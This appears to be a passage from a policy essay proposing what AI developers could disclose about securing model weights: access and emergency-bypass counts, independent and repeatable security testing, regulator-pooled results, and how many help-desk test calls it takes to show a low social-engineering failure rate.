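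- **Access.** The number of people with standing access to weights, in broad bands, with contractors and cloud staff counted separately.
- **Emergency access.** How often staff bypassed the ordinary procedure, and how many of those cases someone reviewed afterwards.

A company could make itself look good by ordering easy tests, so it should say who designed them, whether the testers knew the defences, and which act counted as a failure. An outside group could repeat some of the same tests each year so that readers don't mistake easier tests for better security. If embarrassment is the main obstacle to publishing results, a regulator could pool those of several developers, as the Bank of England does for weaknesses in financial firms, but include the counts.

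A company also needs many test calls to show that its help desk rarely fails. If 59 representative calls produce no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 calls without a failure. If an attacker tries 20 people once each, keeping the chance that at least one of them fails to 5% requires a failure rate of one in 390, and showing a rate that low would take about 1,170 calls without a failure. Few companies would pay people to make that many calls, but synthetic voices could make them affordable.
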